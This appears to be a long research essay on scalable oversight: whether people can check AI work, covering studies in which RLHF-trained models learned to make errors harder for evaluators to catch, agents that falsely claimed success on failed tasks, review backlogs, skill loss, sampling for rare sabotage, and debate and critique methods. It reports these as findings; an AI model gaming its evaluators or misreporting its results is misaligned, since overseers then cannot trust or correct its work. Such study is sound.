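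An overall score can't show whether a person checked anything. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge a model's answers to 1,000 two-choice questions, and the model is right on 750. Ana already knows the correct answers to 400 questions. She accepts the model's answers to the other 600, and 450 of those are right, so she scores 85%. Ben knows none of the correct answers. He researches every question, accepts 95% of the model's right answers and rejects 55% of its wrong ones, and he also scores 85%.

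Ana and Ben both beat the deference baseline by ten points. On questions whose answers neither of them knows, Ana would fall to the baseline of 75%, while Ben would stay at 85% if his research worked as well as before.

Researchers can tell them apart by asking for an answer and a confidence level before showing the model's answer, as Recchia and colleagues did. They can then set aside the questions each person already knew and measure how often that person accepts right and wrong answers to the rest. Ana accepts both equally often, but Ben accepts far fewer of the wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their participants answered one set of questions with the model and a different set without it.

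The share of wrong answers also matters. In some experiments, the model argues for the wrong answer half the time, so participants who always defer score only 50% and researchers have plenty of errors to study. But this removes the main temptation to defer, which is that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues kept that temptation by using a model that was right 75% of the time, which left them only 12 wrong answers. All 106 participants judged the same 12, so the study gives a fairly precise estimate of how people handle those mistakes but a much rougher one of how they would handle others. Improving the rougher estimate would require collecting more of the model's mistakes rather than recruiting more people.

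## Does the gap last as models become more capable and are trained for approval?

The 12 mistakes in Recchia and colleagues' experiment all came from one model, GPT-4. People might find a newer model's mistakes harder to spot, because the model is more capable or because its training rewarded it for winning approval.

### Stronger models' errors are harder to detect

For *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model then judged solutions by all 15, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so that they could compare the errors of weak and strong models on the same problems.

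One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three fields. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Suppose the weaker model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and that the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from either. Checking cuts the share of wrong solutions from 40% to 18% for the weaker model, but from 10% to about 9% for the stronger one. The stronger model's approved work is still better, but mainly because the model makes fewer mistakes, since the judge filters out very few of them.

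As problems got harder, judges accepted fewer correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Stronger models, by contrast, made judges more likely to accept wrong solutions. This is the more dangerous failure, and an experiment that used one model's work and varied only the difficulty could miss it.

Better judges helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65% (guessing would give 50%), however good they were at solving problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models caught more errors on easy problems, but they too were worse at detecting strong models' errors.

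Mistakes in the answer keys may exaggerate the trend. If a key is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a good judge will accept it. Strong models are more likely to produce these correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B may also share some blind spots with Qwen3-32B, since both come from Alibaba, but judges from other companies showed the same trend.

All of these judges were models, so the fall from 68% to 17% is not an estimate for people. Many of the models seem to have checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. People cannot do this for work beyond their own ability, so they have to rely on other signs of quality. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a capable model can easily supply. But people can also run a program, look up a source or ask a colleague,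 and they are less likely than another model to share the producer's blind spots. The direction of the effect is probably the same for people, since Saunders and colleagues found that larger models gave answers that were harder to critique, but its size may differ.

### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators to test the effect of training on two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One model answered two-choice questions about the long QuALITY passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

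Wen and colleagues used automatic rewards in place of human ratings during training. For the questions, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about these passages, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Evaluators' verdicts correlated better with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

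After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output was produced before or after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
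| Evaluators' wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The false acceptance rates come only from tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder tasks can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An evaluator who was unsure counted as disapproving, which adds some errors on correct answers.)

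The evaluators had not become lazier either. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Their error rate rose for nine of the ten students and more than 70% of the readers.

The model's errors changed after training. Before, it sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and it invented more convincing evidence. Its incorrect programs became more tangled and contained fewer of the lines that evaluators checked first, such as those likely to crash on unusual inputs. In one case, the program written after training passed 27% of the APPS tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The program written before training passed 58% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

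Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, using the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training in general. The comparison is harder to interpret for the questions, because this reward did not encourage better arguments, and unconvincing arguments left many evaluators unsure.

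### What the critics found in the code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind these results and found serious problems. The reward models scored answers about a passage without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not tell whether it was true.

The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

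They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but showed both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid the passages from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which is close to guessing, so the full passage made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and they concluded that the original finding was fragile. The model could still have been learning to defend wrong answers more persuasively, because its reward rose while its accuracy stayed near 50%.

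The programming experiment had milder flaws. Its code cut short the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

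Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique. They wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators with little time can't check long articles either, and that many companies also shorten their training texts. A commenter objected that Wen and colleagues had presented their methods as standard practice in the original paper, and that researchers who cited it had understood it that way. The objection is fair, since Wen and colleagues did describe their pipeline as standard and did not mention the missing passages.

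The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF. They are better understood as an example of training against a judge who can't tell right from wrong, like an overseer far beyond the checking limit. When the corrected experiment gave the judge the information it needed, accuracy improved. Both outcomes fit the two-limit picture. The corrected experiment did not show whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become harder for people to catch.

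### Why approval selects for hidden errors

A model's errors can become harder to spot even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a checker catches 90% of a model's obvious errors and 20% of its hidden ones. Each caught error lowers the model's reward, so training discourages obvious errors much more strongly than hidden ones. The table shows two possible results for 1,000 outputs.

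| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Wrong outputs approved | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 100 | 110 of 400 | 28% |
| Training removes most obvious errors | 50 | 100 | 85 of 150 | 57% |
| Training replaces most obvious errors with hidden ones | 50 | 350 | 285 of 400 | 71% |

If training only removes obvious errors, the model makes fewer mistakes and fewer of them get through. The false acceptance rate still doubles, because most of the remaining errors are hidden. If training replaces obvious errors with hidden ones, the model is wrong as often as before, but more than twice as many errors get through. A rising false acceptance rate therefore doesn't show by itself that training has done harm. Researchers also need to know whether the model has become more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment the model had not, so their results look more like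 training replaced obvious errors than only removed them.

The checker in this example never gets worse, but as hidden errors replace obvious ones, its false acceptance rate approaches 80%, the rate for hidden errors alone. *Odds Law* (2026) describes a checker's robustness by this kind of ceiling, the highest false acceptance rate that a producer could achieve by choosing which wrong work to submit. The ceiling is very low for a sound proof checker, whoever wrote the proof. For a human checker, it may be far above the rate in an ordinary test, which uses the errors a model happened to make before anyone trained it against that checker.

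The damage also depends on how the approval is used. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates choosing the best of many outputs using a score whose correlation with true quality is 0.5. Even with 4,096 outputs to choose from, the selected output achieved about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved. The score still helped because its errors were random. But a model in training can learn which mistakes earn high scores and make more of them. The paper cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which optimising against a fixed reward model kept raising the score, while true quality rose and then fell.

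### Questions that people find easy and strong models miss

AI systems that can do very hard tasks fail at easy ones more often than a single scale of difficulty implies. People may therefore be able to catch some errors by a system that surpasses them in most other ways.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, assembled 544 questions that require no expertise, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers wrote the questions so that AI models would get them wrong, and kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it without tools. People typically took about a minute to solve a question.

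The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a set correctly, four times each. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed.

People and models also struggled with different kinds of question. On the initial, larger set of originals, people were least accurate in mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on visual questions (84%). On the final originals, models answered 98% of the mathematics and algorithms questions correctly, but only 83% of the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the categories that people found easier tended to be harder for models. An overseer who can't follow a model's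 proof may therefore still catch its visual mistakes, such as miscounting the keys on a ring.

Kelly and colleagues, though, asked people to answer the questions rather than check a model's answers. Individuals got 91% of the final original questions right, less than the best models scored on the full set. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, a person is right 91% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it will be the model about three quarters of the time. A disagreement would then be a good reason for the person to recheck the answer, but usually not enough to justify overruling the model.

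People may not keep this advantage for long. GPT-6 Astra got every question right on all four tries in 74% of the visual sets, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in 90%. The advantage is also smallest in mathematics and logical deduction, where people do comparatively badly and overseers need it most.

### Three views of how the gap will change

The gap between checking and producing depends on what people can do, so better AI changes it mainly by making work easier or harder for them to check. There is some evidence that the gap widens as models improve, some that it stays the same, and some that it shrinks.

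The gap could widen if better models produce work that is easier for people to check. An AI that supplies a short certificate or a formal proof lets people confirm results they could never have reached, as happened with the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis. Wen and colleagues' control experiment also offers a hint of this, since training on the full set of tests left the programming evaluators more confident and better calibrated. If so, the same people checking the same tasks in the same amount of time should catch a larger share of each new model's errors. But training for approval does not reliably encourage clarity, because clear writing also exposes mistakes.

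The argument for a stable gap is that the effort of checking depends on the task and not on who did it. Multiplying two factors takes the same effort whether a person or an AI found them. *Hard2Verify* suggests that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators to find errors reliably, though its evidence comes from models checking their own steps.

If the gap is stable, the false acceptance rate on a given kind of task should stay about the same from one model to the next, and a limit measured today will still apply next year. But whether the checker can see the outcome directly can matter more than the producer's ability. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that failed at customer-service tasks. Two of Anthropic's models claimed success in about 30% to 35% of their failures, and several other companies' models did so more often. In telecoms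 tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures.

If the gap is shrinking, the false acceptance rate should rise with each new model, even on tasks of the same difficulty, and approval should rise faster than correctness. Zhou and colleagues found the first pattern when models were the judges. Wen and colleagues found both when people judged a model after a single round of training, though there are doubts about their methods. Davidson and colleagues cite a theory that a model's ability to check and its ability to produce converge as it repeatedly improves itself, but this concerns the model's own gap, not people's. For tasks with one right answer, the human gap can't shrink below zero, because people can check any work they could have produced by redoing it.

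Each of the three views may be right about different kinds of work. A stable gap is most plausible where people can check work with a certificate or a proof checker, or by seeing the outcome directly, and the gap could widen as AI makes more work checkable in these ways. A shrinking gap is most plausible where people judge work by reading it, as with informal proofs, research reports and policy advice. For such work, a checking limit measured on this year's model is best treated as an upper bound for next year's.

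Researchers could test this by having the same people check work from several generations of models, on tasks of the same kind and difficulty, without telling them which model produced it. They would need to measure the false acceptance rate separately from the time each check takes. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), checking has become the bottleneck in mathematics because people can now generate papers much faster than referees can review them, but that could happen even if each paper were as easy to check as before.

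## Can oversight fail through volume or lost skill?

Oversight can fail because people examine a piece of work and misjudge it, or because they could judge it correctly but never get to it. The experiments described so far mostly measured the first failure, because participants had to give a verdict on every item. To tell the two apart, an organisation could collect errors that got through, give its checkers ample time with each one, and count how many they catch. Those errors were missed for lack of time or effort, and the rest were beyond the checkers' ability.

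### A wide gap with little checking

The share of work that people can check depends on how much arrives, how long each check takes and how many checkers there are:

$$\text{share checked} = \frac{\text{checkers} \times \text{minutes each has per week}}{\text{items per week} \times \text{minutes per check}}$$

If the result is above 1, reviewers can check everything. Suppose five engineers each spend 20 hours a week reviewing programs that would take a person ten hours to write. A review takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of faulty programs, so the gap is very wide when measured by the time ratio. The company also uses any programs that nobody has reviewed.

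| Programs per week | Minutes per review | Share reviewed | Faulty programs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 100% | 10% |
| 400 | 30 | 50% | 55% |
| 800 | 30 | 25% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 20% | 82% |

In the last row, a better tool has halved the time each review takes without making it less accurate. The gap for each program is therefore wider than in the first row, but the engineers now stop only 18% of the faulty programs, down from 90%.

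The engineers could instead look at all 800 programs for seven and a half minutes each. The company would then record every program as reviewed, but the engineers would catch fewer errors in each one. An outsider who saw only the rising error rate might conclude that the programs had become too difficult for the engineers to judge.

### Two queues in 2026

A single software security flaw can be easy to check, because a working attack shows that the flaw is real. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside partners access to its Mythos model to search for such flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the flaws it finds, assess how serious they are, and write reports for the maintainers who look after each program.

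Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that by 2 November the total was 37,966, of which the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Over about two months, the number of possible flaws had grown by 11,813 and the number reviewed by 1,368, so the reviewed share had fallen from 19% to 17%.

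A second queue forms after review, as flaws wait to be reported and fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 flaws. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and 193 had yet to be reported.

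The count of 217 repairs is probably too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Companies with large security teams seem to cope better. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

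The second queue is only partly a failure of checking, because maintainers must also write and test each repair. But some of the checking has moved to them too. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 reports by early November. They rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, whereas the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. One project's reports may be unrepresentative, and curl's maintainers may define a vulnerability more narrowly. Either way, they had to sort the reports as well as make the repairs.

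The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, instead limited submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), it announced a cap of two papers a month per submitter, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Even at ten minutes per paper, checking a month's submissions would take about 42 people working full time. The cap doesn't limit the number of submitters, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) reports a record 42,152 papers in October.

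### When checking costs more than it seems worth

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe an economy in which the benefits of AI are limited by people's capacity to check its work. They rank all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and give each task two costs.

The first is the cost of having AI do the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Firms automate a task when this cost drops below a worker's wage. The second is the cost of having a person verify the result:

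$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is how long the true outcome takes to appear. That might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. A long wait is expensive even if the inspection is short, because someone remains responsible for the result in the meantime. A firm pays for the check only if it costs less than the firm's verification budget, which is larger when the firm itself would pay for a failure.

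Suppose there are 100 tasks, that harder tasks take longer to show their results, and that firms can afford to verify the easiest 50. When AI can do the easiest 40, firms can verify all of its work. When it can do 80, they can verify 50 of them, or 63%. When it can do all 100, they can verify half. Firms can automate the other half cheaply but can't afford to verify it, and competition pushes them to use the AI's work anyway.

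The share falls in this example only because the tasks that AI learns later are also slower to verify. If the 50 tasks that firms can afford to verify were spread evenly from easy to hard, the share would stay at about 50% however many tasks AI took over. The equations also leave out any backlog of work waiting to be checked. If firms can afford to verify one tax return, tax returns count as verifiable in the model whether AI prepares ten of them or ten million. Catalini and colleagues discuss volume separately and mostly in words. They argue that AI labour grows with investment while human time does not, so people will eventually be able to check only a sample of the work.

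Lost experience can shrink the verifiable share further. In the simplified model, experience settles at

$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

where *T_m* is the time people spend on routine work, *T_sim* is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If automation halves routine work and nobody practises instead, experience eventually halves and verification costs double. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because routine work is how junior staff become experts.

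But that result holds the checker's wage fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, wages rise faster than experience. An expert who works twice as fast might charge three times as much per hour, so each check would cost 50% more. Losing experience would then make checking cheaper. Without evidence on what experts charge, the model can't show whether lost experience raises or lowers the cost of checking.

AI checkers get cheaper as computing power grows, so a firm can use them to record nearly all of its work as verified. But suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and two AI checkers each miss 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, only about four errors get past both. If both checkers share the first AI's misunderstandings, they may miss the same 20. The firm then expects four errors and gets 20, although its records show that every item passed two checks. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence.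 They assume that the penalty for shared faults is large but do not measure it. The problem should be much smaller for a checker that works on different principles, such as Lean's kernel.

### When workers choose not to check

A company may have enough checkers and still get too little checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result, where each extra bit of effort helps less. The worker weighs that effort against their own rewards and penalties, but the employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does.

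In this model, a small change in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour. The paper's default success rates are 75% for a person and 65% for the AI. A fairly efficient worker who checks poorly enough prefers to do everything by hand. If their checking improves slightly past a threshold, their best choice becomes delegating everything and checking lightly. They then catch about 18% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls from 75% to about 70%. The improvement leaves the worker better off because they save effort, but the employer gets worse work.

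The switch is so abrupt partly because the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Real workers may delegate some tasks and keep others. The damage also depends on the AI being worse than the worker. If the AI succeeded at 90% of tasks, delegating without any checks would raise the success rate.

There is some evidence of all-or-nothing checking, but it comes from an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a model checked AI-written briefs against company filings. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer switched from checking little to checking thoroughly, near the point where checking became worthwhile. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared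 with none when it was given the true rate.

### Does human effort have to grow with output?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as *E* small decisions, a fixed fraction of which are new enough that the AI can't guess what the person wants. People must explain those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. Each of these jobs grows in proportion to *E*, so a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. A better AI lowers the effort per decision, but the total still doubles when the task does.

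In Liang's simulations, an AI with average abilities required 0.84 units of human effort per decision, and a more capable one required 0.36. If the better AI led people to take on ten times as many decisions, their total effort would still rise more than fourfold.

Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions, and lists five of them: each decision is independent, each is either new or routine, checking requires inspecting the output, people know what they want in advance, and the AI doesn't learn during the task. The assumption about inspecting the output fails whenever a machine can do the checking, as Lean did for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

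The model also has the weakness of holding the AI's reliability fixed as tasks grow. Liang calculates how often a person must step in to keep the chance of an error-free stretch of work at 80%. The person must check every 22 steps if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and every 223 steps if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. An AI that made a tenth as many errors could therefore do about ten times as much work with the same number of interventions. Human effort would grow only if the amount of work people gave the AI rose faster than its error rate fell.

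### Checking as a skill that people can lose

Catalini and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both treat a worker's skill at checking as a matter of degree. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that open-ended checking can take at least as much competence as doing the work, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. It cites research finding that undergraduates can be poor at judging whether a proof is valid and sometimes rely on its format or use of symbols instead of its logic.

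If checking work takes the same skills as producing it, people who stop producing it may gradually lose the ability to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Machines take over the routine work, while people monitor them and handle the failures with less and less practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that unused skills fade faster for cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than for physical ones.

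The most direct evidence about AI comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Ascertaining Learning*. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. Those students did better during practice than students who never had the tutor, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld answers did not do worse in the exam. The OECD has found a similar pattern, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). In several studies, people performed better while they had generative AI, but once they lost access they had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

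These results concern learners, who may never have acquired the skill. Experts risk losing a skill they already have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. But some of the evidence on AI use compares heavy and light users at a single point in time, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cautions that such comparisons can't show that anyone's skill has declined. People with weaker skills may simply use AI more.

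Bastani and colleagues also tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could find errors in someone else's solutions. A better test for oversight would give workers a set of outputs with known errors, let some use AI heavily for a year while others kept doing the work by hand, and then compare their false acceptance rates on a similar set. Calculators suggest that some skills would survive, since people's understanding of mathematics did not collapse when they stopped doing arithmetic by hand. *Ascertaining Learning* replies that students learned the basics first and that calculators could do only a narrow part of the work.

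Lost skill could also make the gap misleading as a measure. Suppose heavy use of AI lowers people's producing limit from 40 to 25 and their checking limit from 65 to 55. The gap grows from 25 points to 30, but people can oversee less than before. Anyone tracking oversight therefore needs to report the checking limit as well as the gap.

The law hardly addresses this decline. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's survey of 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely could not provide the oversight that the policies required,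 and that the policies could create a false sense of security.

### Which problems more checkers would solve

*AI alignment is a human problem*, UK AI Security Institute research by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. The bottlenecks need different remedies, and hiring more people helps mainly with one. The examples in the table come from earlier in this section and from the experiments and cases above.

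| Bottleneck | Example | Would more checkers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention and throughput | More than 31,000 possible software flaws awaiting outside review | Yes, if they are qualified |
| Expertise-limited verification | Laypeople judging answers about surgery or Lojban | Only if they have the expertise |
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Trusting an answer more because a search found nothing against it | Only if their biases differ |
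| Plural and contested values | Professionals disagreeing about which report is better | They could measure the disagreement but not settle it |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Judging what would have happened without a new tax | Not much |

Lost skill can turn a shortage of time into a shortage of expertise. A company with a backlog can hire experienced reviewers as long as they exist. If the whole profession has stopped training new reviewers, extra money will mostly raise the wages of those who remain.

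### Checking less of the work by hand

The capacity sum is based on a person examining every item, but organisations can avoid this in several ways. Automatic tests and proof checkers can settle many cases before anyone reads the work. People then need to check only what the tests don't cover and whether the tests measure the right thing.

Triage directs people to the items most likely to cause harm. The engineers who can review a quarter of 800 programs would catch about 23% of the faulty ones if they chose at random, but 72% if the quarter they chose contained 80% of the faulty programs. This works only if they can predict where faults are likely to be from something quicker to check than a full review, such as the type of program or the parts of the system it changes.

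Sampling instead tests whether the AI is reliable enough to use without checking everything. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total output. If people check 300 randomly chosen items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, whether the AI produced ten thousand items or ten million.

Lijo uses this to calculate when people can safely stop checking. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an uncaught error takes up 600 minutes later. Routine checking is then worth the time only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, people would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. At 12 minutes each, this would take about 70 hours, less than a week's work for the five engineers. They would have to repeat it for each new model and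 each new kind of task.

A sample can easily miss rare but serious failures. If an AI sabotaged one item in 100,000, a sample of 352 would have about a 0.4% chance of including a sabotaged item. People must also recognise the errors in the sample. If they miss 40% of them, they need about 590 clean drafts instead of 352 for the same confidence. If they miss nearly all of them, they can learn almost nothing about how often the AI is wrong, even from a very large clean sample.

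## How far does AI assistance extend what people can check?

People who miss nearly all of an AI's errors can't oversee it alone, but they may still recognise an error once something points it out. Leike made this point with the example of the code base, in which an assistant found the bug and the overseer only had to confirm it. If an AI assistant searches for the errors, oversight depends on how hard a criticism people can judge, and judging a criticism may be much easier than judging the whole work.

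The earlier overseers who were far beyond their checking limit approved 48 of 60 good programs and 32 of 40 bad ones. Suppose an AI critic points out a real bug in 70% of the bad programs, and the overseers recognise the bug 90% of the time. They now reject about 25 bad programs because of the criticism. If they approve 80% of the other 15, as before, 12 bad programs get through instead of 32, and 80% of the programs they approve are correct, up from 60%. This assumes that the critic never leads them to reject a good program they would have approved, and that the bugs it misses are no harder for people to spot than the rest.

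### From imitation to debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used complexity theory to examine how far AI assistance could, in principle, extend what a judge can check. It replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, that answers yes or no, and gave the AI unlimited computing power. Each extra step in the exchange lets the same judge settle harder questions.

| What the AI supplies | What the judge does | Questions the judge can settle | Matching training method |
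|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the judge's own answers | Answers the question | P | Imitation |
| An answer | Checks the answer | NP | Human ratings |
| An answer and the best objection to it | Checks the objection | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Critiques |
| A fixed number *n* of statements, each answering the last | Checks the final statement | *n*th level of the hierarchy | Critiques of critiques |
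| A debate whose length can grow with the question | Checks the final statement | PSPACE | Debate |

The polynomial hierarchy is the series of classes above NP mentioned earlier. PSPACE is thought to be larger, and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The third row deals with a weakness of NP, which is that claims of absence may have no certificate. In symbols, the judge is now settling whether

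$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that for the question *q* there is an answer *x* that the judge would still accept after hearing any objection *y*. An overseer can't confirm directly that a program has no security flaw. But if a critic able to find any flaw is rewarded for finding one, and names none, the overseer has good evidence that there is none.

A debate with more rounds can reduce a large question to one that a judge can easily check. Suppose two debaters are asked how many prime numbers lie below 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range that add up to it. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 40 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether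 it is prime. If Alice's counts are correct from the start, Bob cannot win.

### What the theory idealises

Irving and colleagues called these comparisons "analogies only". Real models have limited computing power and may miss the decisive objection. To know which of Alice's counts is wrong, Bob could have to count hundreds of billions of numbers himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that ease this problem. The honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

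The theory also assumes the judge always gets the last step right. Human judges have prior beliefs and limited patience, and may prefer the more fluent argument. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said only experiments could show where it holds.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into an argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) gives the example of a debater that has to predict the next word in a document. The debater may favour one word because of statistical patterns it can't describe, but find another word easier to defend. Training through debate could then reward the more defensible answer over the more accurate one. This is the same problem as the CD gap, in which a model's verdicts reflect flaws that its critiques don't mention.

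### What a critic adds

Saunders and colleagues tested the case in the third row of the table by asking labellers to read summaries of long passages and write down every flaw they could find. Labellers who also saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers without help.

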